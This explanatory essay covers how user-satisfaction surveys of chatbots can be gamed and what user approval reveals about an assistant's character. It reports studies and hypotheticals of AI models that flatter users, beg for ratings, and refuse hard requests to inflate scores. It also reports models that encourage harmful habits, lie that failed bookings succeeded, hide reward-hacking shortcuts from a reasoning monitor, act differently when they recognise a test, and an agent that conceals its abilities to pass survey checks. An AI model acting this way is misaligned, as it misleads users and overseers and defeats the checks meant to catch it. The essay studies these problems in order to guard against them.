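A careful protocol helps little if the company running it can quietly skip steps that would make the company look bad. Gaming means raising a measured score without improving what the score is meant to measure, and much of it happens without anyone meaning to cheat. A company can game a measure by choosing convenient users, dates or questions, and a model can learn to game it during training. Respondents can also distort the results, for example by clicking at random to collect a payment.

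### Choosing whom to ask

Suppose a chatbot solves the user's problem in 60% of conversations. A week later, 90% of users stand by the conversation if it solved their problem, and 40% do if it didn't. Across all conversations, the share who stand by them is

0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 40% = 70%

The company sends its survey mostly to people whose conversation ended with a "thank you", so 90% of the invitations follow solved problems. The result is then

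0.90 × 90% + 0.10 × 40% = 85%

An operator can raise its survey scores without changing the assistant by not surveying people whose conversations failed. This decision may seem considerate, because people who have just failed to get help rarely want a questionnaire.

Anyone with access to the grouped figures can detect selective surveying by comparing the surveyed conversations with all conversations. If 90% of the surveyed ones ended well but only 60% of all of them did, the selection wasn't random. Reweighting the answers to match all conversations would bring the figure back to 70%. But a classifier usually labels which problems were solved, and if it labelled too many as solved, the corrected figure would again be too high.

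Weighting the responses can't correct for users the company never invites. The consultancy Bain describes a call centre manager who surveyed only customers whose cases had ended in their favour. A chatbot company that did the same would overstate its results.

The time and place of a survey also matter. Bain promotes the Net Promoter Score, which is the percentage of customers who rate their likelihood of recommending a company at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it 6 or lower. When a restaurant chain wanted to buy a competitor, a market researcher surveyed the competitor's customers as they left and found a score of almost 40. A later email survey of a broader group produced a score of −39. The surveys reached different people at different times, so it's unclear which difference mattered more.

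Failing to follow up with people who ignore a survey can inflate a score just as much. In an example from Bain, the score is 50 among the 20% of customers who respond, but −22 among all customers.

### Choosing what to publish

A company that asks enough questions can get a favourable result by luck. If it compares two equally good versions of its assistant, using eight questions at three different delays, the chance that the new version looks significantly better at least once could be as high as 46%. A company that published only its favourable results would often have one to report, even without any real improvement. Reports that give the answer to only one question from a long questionnaire, or that feature a different question each year, are grounds for suspicion.

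### Begging for good scores

When people's income depends on a survey, they can pressure customers for high scores or fill in the survey themselves, as staff at some car dealerships have done. Manufacturers survey buyers and penalise dealers whose scores fall short of perfect. According to Consumerist's *Car Dealerships Still Don't Understand How Customer Surveys Should Work* (2015), one salesperson lost $100 of a $150 commission if a customer rated the snacks only 8 out of 10. Staff called or emailed customers to make them feel guilty about giving less than full marks. In Consumerist's *Yet Another Car Dealership Begs For Perfect Survey Scores* (2014), a salesperson recalls that his dealership gave customers free petrol in return for letting staff fill in the survey.

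In Edmunds' *Why Car Salespeople Beg for Top Customer Survey Scores*, a former sales manager says he sometimes turned away a very unhappy customer because the bad survey would have hurt him more than the lost sale. Insiders' anecdotes don't show how common it is to beg for scores or turn customers away, but a chatbot could do both. It could end its replies by saying how much a good rating would mean to it. It could also refuse difficult requests, and if the survey left out refusals, its score would rise while it helped fewer people.

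Both tactics are easy to detect. A company can use a classifier to find replies in which the assistant mentions ratings or surveys, and it can check whether refusals rise along with the score. It should also survey people whose requests the assistant refused.

Bain blames managers for survey begging, mainly because they tie employees' pay to their scores. However, the market research magazine Quirk's reports that satisfaction scores are an important factor in promotions at the car rental company Enterprise, yet there is little manipulation because the company strictly enforces a ban on it. Enterprise can dismiss staff who break the rule, whereas car manufacturers can't dismiss the employees of independent dealers. A chatbot company controls its model completely, but training the model on survey scores is like tying an employee's pay to them, and would conflict with instructions not to beg.

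### When the company's model conducts the interview

A company may also use its own model to interview users, as Anthropic did for *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026). Anthropic first tested its interview tool, a version of Claude instructed to act as an interviewer, on 1,250 professionals. In December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part, and within a week 80,508 people from 159 countries had given interviews in 70 languages.

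The tool asked everyone the same main questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. It asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how AI might develop in ways that went against their values. Classifiers built on Claude then sorted the answers by people's main hope, concerns and overall attitude to AI. Claude also picked out representative quotes, which Anthropic's staff checked for personal details before publication.

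Anthropic acknowledges several biases. The participants were active users who had already found Claude worth using. The interview asked about hopes before concerns, which may have led participants to dwell on the positive. They may also have put less effort into the later questions.

Anthropic argues that these biases can't explain one of its main findings, that people who value a benefit of AI are also more likely to fear the harm that goes with it. If the order of the questions had caused this, the link should have been about equally strong for every topic, but it was nearly twice as strong for some as for others. This is a reasonable defence of that finding, but it doesn't apply to the simple percentages, such as the 67% of people with a positive attitude to AI.

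In the study's most favourable result, 81% of respondents said yes when the tool asked whether AI had "ever taken a step" towards what they wanted. That question is very easy to say yes to, because someone whom a chatbot had helped once and misled ten times could truthfully do so.

Anthropic also interviewed only users. Their second most common main hope, held by 13.7%, was what Anthropic calls personal transformation, which includes emotional wellbeing and companionship. When Anthropic separately asked Americans in general to choose their top three hopes from a list of 17, therapy and reducing loneliness came near the bottom. Choosing from a list differs from talking freely, so this isn't a clean comparison, but a company that listened only to its users would probably overestimate how many people want emotional support from AI.

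People may also be polite to an interviewer that resembles the product. In a 1999 experiment, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. They gave higher ratings when the same computer asked for them than when they answered on another computer or on paper. Some research suggests that people admit embarrassing things more readily to a computer than to a person. People interviewed by Claude might therefore be more open about loneliness but also rate Claude more generously.

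A company can measure how much the interviewer affects users' answers by randomly assigning users to its own model, a different company's model, or a plain form with the same questions. If 78% of users interviewed by the company's model still approve of their earlier conversations, compared with 70% of those who fill out the form, using the model instead of the form raises approval by about eight points.

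If the same model also sorts the answers, it may misjudge them in the same way that it misjudged the original conversations. For example, a model that can't detect its own flattery may label a user's account of being flattered as "emotional support". People outside the company could check for this by sorting a random sample of interviews without seeing the model's labels. This seems feasible because Anthropic's privacy terms for interviews since 23 March 2026 allow it to share participants' answers with outside researchers, subject to participants' choices.

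### Training a model on users' approval

If a company rewards its model for high survey scores, training will favour any behaviour that raises them, whether or not it helps users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied an early form of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other models. In each round, the model had thousands of conversations, and training made it more likely to give the kinds of reply that had earned a thumbs-up.

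Some of the simulated users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as taking drugs, and rated the model highly when it encouraged them. Others wanted to book a trip, but the booking system failed in a way they couldn't see. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging harmful habits and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

In another experiment, as few as 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average score would barely reveal this. If 2% of a chatbot's users are easily flattered, and flattery raises the share of them who later endorse their conversations from 50% to 100%, the overall figure rises by one percentage point, which a company would take for a small improvement. The company should report scores separately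 for vulnerable users, such as those who were lonely at the start, and check what happened to them afterwards.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding standard safety examples to the training data improved the model's results on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases, but in the booking scenario the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of their trips. The harmful models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy.

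Williams and colleagues used models that are now old and weak, and they designed simulated users to reward bad behaviour. Their experiments show that training on users' ratings can produce such behaviour, but they don't measure how often this happens in commercial models. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is the best-known real case in which such training may have contributed to flattery.

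Training can also teach a model to keep quiet about what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released in October, covers how often a model took shortcuts, and how often it mentioned them, in a training run where the scoring could see its written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting credit for a task without properly doing it, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures:

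| | Result |
|---|---|
| Language about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide, for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start of training, it took about 126 by the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scorer, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that exposing the reasoning to scoring caused the change. This was a small run and not part of any released model.

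The signs of regret that researchers look for in chatbot conversations could also be gamed. If a company penalised its model whenever a user wrote "I should never have listened to you", the model might learn to give better advice, but it might also learn to steer people away from complaining. A fall in complaints would then be weak evidence of better advice unless a survey outside the chat showed a similar fall in regret.

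Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks than earlier ones. But it is easier to train a model not to cheat when someone can check its work, and a company often can't check whether personal advice was good. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring how strongly training favours a particular trait. A company could perhaps use this method to find out whether rewarding survey scores would make its model more flattering.

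### Whether later judgements are harder to game

A natural response to these problems is to train on later judgements instead of immediate ones. When users rate advice straight away, their rating depends on how well they expect it to turn out, and a model can raise their expectations without improving the advice. If they rate it after they know the result, false hopes should no longer raise the rating.

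*RLHS* tested this with 200 people, who each used one of two chatbots to shop for products such as televisions. Each had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. One chatbot had been trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings that took simulated results into account. A language model, not people, gave these ratings. After deciding whether to buy, the shoppers rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return their purchases.

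| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

The value was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The immediate ratings hardly differed, but were slightly higher for the chatbot that led people to worse decisions. In the paper's example, that chatbot claims two televisions have 8K resolution when neither does.

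This supports the use of later judgements, but only if the assistant's words affect the result people see solely through what people did because of them. *RLHS* meets this condition by keeping the conversation out of the simulation that produces the result. Even the assistant's own model can run the simulation, because the assistant gains nothing by distorting a forecast that doesn't depend on its words. The buyers in the experiment also learned the truth from the researchers, not from the chatbot.

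Real users often never find out. In an invented example, 90% of users stand by a confident but wrong answer as long as they believe it, and 20% do once they discover the mistake. If the assistant honestly says that it doesn't know, 60% stand by the conversation. If k is the share of misled users who have found out by the time of the survey, the wrong answer scores

90% − k × 70 points

Bluffing scores higher than honesty if fewer than about 43% of users have found out that the answer was wrong. If 30% have found out after a week, the wrong answer scores 69%, and training on that survey would encourage bluffing. If 60% have found out after three months, it scores 48%, and training on the later survey would encourage honesty. But an assistant that told users they didn't need to check with anyone else could cut that 60% to 40%. The wrong answer would then score 62% after three months, and bluffing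 would again score higher than honesty.

An assistant can also affect later judgements in other ways:

- **Memory:** It may bring up the conversation again in later chats and describe it favourably, so that users remember its version of events.
- **Expectations:** It may tell users that things usually get worse before they get better. When the advice fails, they then see the failure as a sign of progress.
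- **The follow-up:** It may deliver the questionnaire itself, be especially warm the day before, or help the user write the answers.

Suppose Ruth sends her brother the message that the chatbot drafted, and he doesn't reply. She asks the chatbot why, and it says his silence proves how little he cares. When the survey arrives a week later, she knows that he didn't reply, but she has also heard the chatbot's explanation. She stands by the message more firmly than if he had sent an irritated reply. Delaying the survey another three months would give the chatbot more time to persuade her.

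A company can guard against this by asking users at the time of the conversation what result they would consider a success, then comparing that with what happened. It can also send the follow-up through a separate channel and withhold its timing from the assistant. If the advice concerned a fact, an independent expert can give a sample of users the right answer before asking whether they still approve of the conversation, as the researchers did for the shoppers. Ruth's quarrel has no right answer, so her later judgement will be harder to separate from the chatbot's influence.

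### Paid, careless and automated respondents

People who answer a survey for money or a free month of the product may click through it without reading. This hardly affects common answers but can badly distort rare ones. If 2% of users can't stop using a chatbot even though they want to, and 3% of respondents answer a yes-or-no question about this at random, the survey will show

0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 50% ≈ 3.4%

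Careless respondents almost double the apparent size of the problem. They tend to finish very quickly or agree with opposite statements, and they may describe a conversation that, according to the usage log, never took place. Researchers often exclude them. But people who are exhausted or depressed may also struggle to concentrate, so a study of wellbeing should report its results with and without these careless respondents.

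A program can also answer a survey in place of a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completed surveys and passed 99.8% of the quality checks. These included logic puzzles and questions that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, where the agent had to hide its ability to answer in order to pass. Euronews' *AI poses 'existential threat' to polling, mimicking human responses almost perfectly* (2025) reports that such agents can easily be programmed to push a survey's results in a chosen direction. Someone could use one to make a chatbot look good or bad.

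It is less clear how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues' *Reply to Westwood* (2026) argues that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than remaining in a paid panel, which tracks people's devices and past answers. It also points out that Westwood did not release the agent's code, so others can't test the claims. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One co-author of the reply works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in defending online panels. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found no infiltration yet, but several of the study's authors also had ties to Prolific.

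Human fraud may still be a larger problem than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people who buy and sell accounts on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, so they can take surveys for money. Many answers that looked automated came from people abroad who spoke little English.

Fake respondents are harder to create when a company surveys its own users, because each would need an account with a believable history. But a real user can still hand the survey to an AI agent. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) studied participants who used language models to answer open-ended questions in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*. Users surveyed about a chatbot could easily have that same chatbot write what they regret about it. Suspiciously similar answers from different people are one sign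 of this. The company can reduce the temptation by keeping written answers short. It can also ask respondents whether they used AI and make clear that they will be paid either way.

### How well the safeguards work

Keeping a measure out of training is probably the most useful safeguard, but it is hard to do. A company that never uses survey scores as a reward may still select for them by testing several versions of its model and releasing the one with the highest score. Suppose ten versions are equally good, with a true score of 80%, and each gets 400 answers. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of two percentage points, and the highest of the ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true score. The winner would therefore score about 83% without being any better than the others. The company should survey a new group of users about the winner and report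 that result instead.

A chatbot company still needs some survey results it can act on, since a measure that never influenced any decision would be useless. Great Brook's *Surveys' Negative Impact on Customer Satisfaction* argues that a tool meant to help managers improve a service becomes compromised once it is also used to judge their performance. The company could respond by running two surveys, one for the product team to use freely and another that a separate team keeps for judging the result. If the first score rose from 70% to 80% and the second only from 70% to 72%, most of the apparent improvement would be suspect. The second survey should include outcome checks, since a model that has learned to please people may do well on any question about how they feel.

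Pre-registration means publishing the questions, the method for choosing users and the planned analysis before collecting any answers. This makes hiding an unwelcome result, or switching to a question with better-looking results, much harder. It doesn't stop a company from choosing an easy question, and it has no effect on a model that has learned to game the measure.

Rotating questions makes it harder to train a model for a particular wording. A company could write 40 questions and ask each user six of them, so that 4,000 respondents would give about 600 answers to each. But validated scales lose much of their value if researchers change them, and new wording can shift the answers even when users feel the same. The company should keep a few questions constant. When it replaces a question, it should give half the respondents the old version and half the new one for a while, to measure the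 difference.

If an outside team runs the survey, chooses the users itself and contacts them directly, the company cannot survey selectively as in the first example. For some surveys, Bain describes also hiding the sponsor's name from respondents and the respondents' names from the sponsor. Hiding the sponsor is difficult when the questions are about one conversation with one chatbot, because they reveal who the sponsor is. The outside team also depends on the company for accounts and logs, as in Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, and often for money, so it needs a contract that guarantees its right to publish.

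Full release means publishing every question and result, along with the number of people invited, the number who answered and each group's chance of being invited. With those figures, readers could have corrected the 85% in the first example to 70% themselves. Publishing the exact questions lets developers train for them, so it conflicts with rotation. The company can resolve this by publishing each question once it is retired and letting outside researchers see the full list in the meantime. To protect privacy, it may also have to combine small groups or add noise to their results.

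A company that can't do all of this can still pay for a small independent check. If an outside team got 500 answers from a random sample of users, its estimate would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. As long as most of the people invited replied, the team could catch a company that reports 85% when the true figure is 70%. The team would still be misled if the chatbot had persuaded users that bad advice was good, because they would give the team the same answers they gave the company.

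## What the results say about an assistant's character

Suppose an outside team surveys a random sample of users, nearly everyone answers, and 85% stand by their conversations. The company would need a further argument to claim that its assistant is honest and cares about the people who use it, because the survey covered only users and their conversations.

### The case for trusting users' verdict

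People judge each other's character largely by how they behave over time. An adviser who cares about a client should give advice that usually turns out well and that the client is later glad of. An assistant with a good character should therefore receive high endorsement from its users and lead to good outcomes for them.

Surveys and outcome checks also cover situations that test writers would not think to include. Ruth has asked her chatbot about benefit forms, her father's doctors and her brother's silence, sometimes all in one night. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than it does with Ruth.

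Users can also come to recognise flattery later. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) draws on users' posts about ChatGPT. Some users realised that their confidence rested on flattery, lost motivation and began to doubt their work. They would probably not stand by those conversations in a survey. But other users liked the flattery, and some compared it to what therapists do.

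### The honest shopkeeper

Immanuel Kant gave a reason for doubt in 1785 with the example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. His customers get what they pay for and have no complaints, but their satisfaction doesn't show whether he would stay honest if cheating were more profitable.

Telling users what they want to hear is an assistant's equivalent of cheating. A frank assistant and a flattering one can give the same reply when the truth is welcome, and users will be equally happy with both. When the truth is unwelcome, their replies differ, and the flattering assistant may get the better rating.

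### Experiments on flattering AI

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what users have done or plan to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 of the cases, someone had described a conflict on a Reddit forum and its members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of those cases.

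The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot. The table shows how flattering replies changed people's answers compared with critical replies.

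| Measure | Change with flattering replies |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right, imagined conflicts | +43% to +62% |
| Belief that they were in the right, real conflicts | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, imagined conflicts | −21% to −28% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, real conflicts | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% to +15% |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +6% to +8% |
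| Trust in its integrity | +6% to +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% |

Integrity is part of character, and people trusted the flattering version's integrity more. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. A company therefore can't rely on users to tell it whether its assistant is honest.

Flattery also affected what people wrote to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had read critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

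The experiments had no neutral version, so some of the difference could come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one. A single conversation with the flattering assistant did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

It is also unclear how many people in the live experiment were really in the wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the paper's preprint that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, so some people who became surer they were right may have been right.

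Participants gave their ratings right after reading or chatting, so they might have changed their minds later. But the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that more time with a flattering assistant doesn't put people off. People in that trial consistently found it more helpful than the neutral one and were more willing to act on its advice. They also felt increasingly understood by it, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. They did not feel better understood by other people, and they became no more open to the possibility that they were wrong.

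However, flattery doesn't always win approval. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions without a chatbot, some after talking to an ordinary one and some after talking to a more flattering one. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet it moved people away from their leanings on average, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push people further towards their leanings.

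Users found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest existing models may already flatter users about as much as they like. If so, a high score is some evidence against clumsy flattery, but very little against flattery at the level people enjoy. The result also may not apply to conversations like Ruth's, because people have less pride at stake in an investment exercise than in a family quarrel.

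### How far approval should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a survey result should count. Suppose an assistant is either frank, meaning that it tells users unwelcome truths when they matter, or flattering. The rule is

odds after the finding = odds before × (chance of the finding if frank / chance if flattering)

Someone who considers the two equally likely starts with odds of 1. Assume that a frank assistant would get high endorsement with probability 0.8 and a flattering one with probability 0.6. After a survey that finds high endorsement, the odds are

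1 × 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33

which is a 57% chance that the assistant is frank. The survey has raised it by only seven percentage points.

A poor result would be more informative. A frank assistant would get one with probability 0.2 and a flattering assistant with probability 0.4, so the odds that the assistant is frank would fall to 0.5, or a probability of 33%.

Now suppose independent reviewers look at conversations where frankness would have cost the assistant the user's approval. They know the facts, and they judge whether the assistant told the user. A frank assistant passes this check with probability 0.7, since reviewers make mistakes and even a frank assistant may sometimes be too gentle. A flattering one passes with probability 0.1. If the assistant passes, the odds become

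1.33 × 0.7/0.1 ≈ 9.3

or a 90% chance of frankness. The check alone would have raised it to 88%, so the survey adds very little.

Later surveys add less evidence than the first because they largely repeat it. If flattery won users over in January, it will probably do so again in February. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply by 1.33 for each of five monthly surveys, which would give 81%.

All these probabilities are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. Someone who thinks that training on user approval usually produces flattery might start with a 20% chance that the assistant is frank. The survey would raise that to 25%, and the check to 70%. In personal conflicts, the results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that a flattering assistant might be more likely than a frank one to get high endorsement. If the 0.8 and 0.6 were swapped, a high score would lower the chance of frankness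 from 50% to 43%.

### Findings that flattery would rarely produce

By the same rule, a finding is strong evidence that an assistant is frank if a flattering one would rarely produce it, even if a frank one wouldn't always produce it. The probabilities in this table are also invented, and the last column starts from even odds.

| Finding | If frank | If flattering | Chance of frankness |
|---|---|---|---|
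| High endorsement overall | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| Users return less once their problem is solved | 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% |
| People who disliked the advice did well because of it | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% |
| Users later value being disagreed with | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |

A flattering assistant has few chances to earn later approval for disagreeing with a user, because it rarely disagrees about anything that matters to them. If the chatbot had told Ruth that her draft was unfair to her brother, and a month later she said she was glad it had, her answer would be much better evidence about its character than her approval would be if it had praised the draft. The survey has to include people who left in anger. Reviewers should also check whether the assistant was right, because one that contradicts everybody will sometimes be right by luck.

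A general survey would contain few cases of an assistant pushing back in an emotional conversation. Anthropic found that only 2.9% of Claude.ai conversations were emotional ones, such as counselling or coaching, and that Claude rarely pushed back in them. If it pushed back in 10% of them, a random sample of 1,000 Claude.ai conversations would contain about three examples. To get enough examples, a company would have to look for these conversations and sample them more heavily.

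**Less use once a problem is solved.** Once the benefit office has approved her claim, Ruth should have little reason to keep asking about the forms. An assistant that prolongs worry or offers endless reassurance would keep her coming back. But people also use an assistant less when they give up, so this finding needs an outcome check showing that the problem was solved. It is weaker evidence about character than the other two findings because a flattering assistant can also fill in a form correctly.

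The man who resented a chatbot for talking him out of a bad loan may still be better off a year later. A pleasant conversation can't explain that outcome, because he didn't have one. A comparison group is necessary here too, since some people who disliked the advice would have turned down the loan anyway. If people who loved the advice did worse than similar people who never received it, flattery is a likely explanation.

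Wellbeing scores are less useful for telling assistants apart. In the relationship-seeking trial, changing an assistant's manner changed how attached people became to it but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

### When the assistant has changed the user's standards

All these findings are harder to interpret if the assistant has changed what the user wants. Someone with a false belief may change their mind when they learn the facts. But if months of conversations have led Ruth to believe that a good relative always takes her side, she can know all the facts and still sincerely endorse every conversation, because the chatbot meets that standard and her brother doesn't.

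Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem mathematically. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and being shown one is worth −100 to him. But it also turns him into a believer, and from then on each one is worth +100. The best policy for an AI system depends on which Bob does the scoring:

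| Whose judgement counts | Value of showing him three | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Shows none |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Converts him |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | Converts him |

A later survey uses the judgement in the last row. This is usually defended on the grounds that people's views improve with time and thought, which is also the argument for reflective endorsement. But that argument doesn't account for the possibility that the assistant changed their views, and Carroll and colleagues warn that relying on the later judgement gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people.

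Relying on Bob's original judgement doesn't solve the problem. If he had been a believer from the start, the system would work to keep him one. A therapy chatbot that served only a patient's original wishes might similarly encourage unhealthy habits of thought the patient would otherwise have come to question.

Readers also can't tell from the numbers which changes are good. The table for Bob's conversion would look the same if a chatbot had talked a reluctant man into exercise that he then came to enjoy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count. Each either allows influence that people might object to or is so cautious that the system can do very little. Their examples are deliberately simple and don't show how often real assistants change people's standards.

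### Earlier commitments, outsiders and breaks

One response is to record what users want before the assistant has had much chance to influence them. If Ruth said in March that she wanted to stay on speaking terms with her brother, researchers can remind her of this in a September survey and ask whether the conversations helped. If she no longer cares, they can ask what changed her mind. People have a right to change their minds, so the earlier answer shouldn't automatically override the later one. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a young man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life, so an assistant that held him to that ambition would make him miserable.

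Third parties can also judge the conversation. They need to know the facts and should not have talked to the same assistant about their own quarrels, or it may have changed their standards too. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers questions they could use about uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement. People who used the scale rated chatbots designed to be very sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations higher than chatbots designed not to be, so a randomly chosen rating of a sycophantic chatbot would exceed one of a non-sycophantic chatbot about 95% of the time. Subtler flattery would be harder to spot. Third parties also bring their own norms, and they know Ruth's brother less well than she does.

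A third option is to survey people after a break. A company could randomly assign some users to two weeks without AI, then ask both groups about conversations from before the break. If 80% of those who kept using the assistant still approved of those conversations but only 65% of those who took the break did, some of the approval would depend on continued use. Zhao and colleagues found that a two-week break reduced loneliness, but they did not test whether it changed people's views of earlier conversations. The people who depend most on a chatbot may be unwilling to take a break. New standards may also outlast the break, just as Bob would remain a believer.

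Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, under which an assistant's influence is acceptable only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no assistant. A survey could approximate this by counting only conversations that meet both the user's earlier and present standards. This count would leave out some changes for the better, such as when a man discovers that he likes exercise, but it would be a useful minimum to report next to the ordinary endorsement figure.

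### Rare faults, other people and hidden aims

A good average says little about rare failures. Anthropic surveyed 624 Claude users twice. Suppose a study of that size asked about some serious harm and nobody reported it. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding no cases solves

(1 − p)^624 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/624, or about 1 in 200. Among a million users, that would be almost 5,000 people. If the harm affected 1 in 1,000 users, a sample of 624 would miss it completely 54% of the time. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 people with no cases among them.

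This assumes that everyone who suffered the harm would report it. If only a fifth would, finding no cases among 624 people is compatible with a rate of about 1 in 42. People misled by an assistant are especially unlikely to report it.

Users also can't report harm that falls on someone else. Nobody surveys Ruth's brother, who received the message and whose relationship with her may have ended because of it. The moral verdicts and scripted messages that Sharma and colleagues found in Claude conversations can hurt people like him. An honest, caring assistant would consider these people too. Researchers could invite both sides of a conflict to a study, but the other side would have to agree, and asking them would reveal that the user had discussed them with a chatbot.

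Chatbots may also cause slow harm that nobody connects with a particular conversation. Myra Cheng, who led the experiments on flattering AI, told Stanford (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations.

Hidden aims are harder still for users to notice. If an assistant chose among equally good hotels by favouring the one that pays its developer, every guest might enjoy their stay and still think the advice was good. The preference would show up only across thousands of recommendations, which no single user sees.

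Users' satisfaction also doesn't show how the assistant would behave in situations they never create. An assistant that helps millions of people with letters and recipes might still hide its own mistake if it were running a company's accounts and expected nobody to check. Its character includes what it would do in that situation, and a larger sample of letters and recipes provides little evidence about that.

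### What transcripts and tests add

Reviewers who read transcripts, with users' permission, can catch what users missed by checking facts, looking for unwelcome information that the assistant left out, and noting whether it considered the other person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues found that this consideration was less common in flattering replies. An automated analysis of many conversations could also detect the bias towards certain hotels. Anthropic has published the grouped data from its three outside studies, so other researchers can at least re-examine the results. However, transcripts only cover situations that have already happened.

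Behavioural tests can create the missing situations and change one thing at a time. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to be frank, mildly flattering or strongly flattering, and without such instructions. One test described 1,591 conflicts twice, once from each side, and counted how often the model told both sides they weren't in the wrong. Another asked factual questions and then had a simulated user repeatedly insist on a wrong answer.

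| Instructions | Told both sides they weren't in the wrong | Correct answers after pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 19% | 82% |
| None | 25% | 60% |
| Mildly flattering | 41% | 45% |
| Strongly flattering | 63% | 9% |

All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test without pressure, so an ordinary test of ability would not have shown the differences between them.

Users' ratings would have been misleading. When 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, they rated the frank one lowest for respect and satisfaction. Another 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions, so an outcome check would have missed the difference in frankness too. The study can't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the ratings and the accuracy scores came from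 different tasks. The frank version may also have been rated lower partly because it expressed disagreement less warmly.

Flattery also takes several forms, so one test isn't enough to measure it. Naveed and Fain found that the mildly and strongly flattering versions validated users equally often, in 94% of replies. But the strongly flattering version accepted the user's framing in 72% of replies, compared with 59% for the milder one. The version without special instructions resisted factual pressure far better than either, but it praised work that the user claimed to like just as readily.

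A company can use transcripts to make its tests more realistic. Reviewers could collect real conversations in which the truth was unwelcome, change the personal details, and give the same problems to each new version of the assistant. They could then compare its test results with its behaviour in similar conversations after release. If the assistant is frank in 90% of the tests but only 60% of the real conversations, either the tests are too easy or it behaves differently when it recognises a test.
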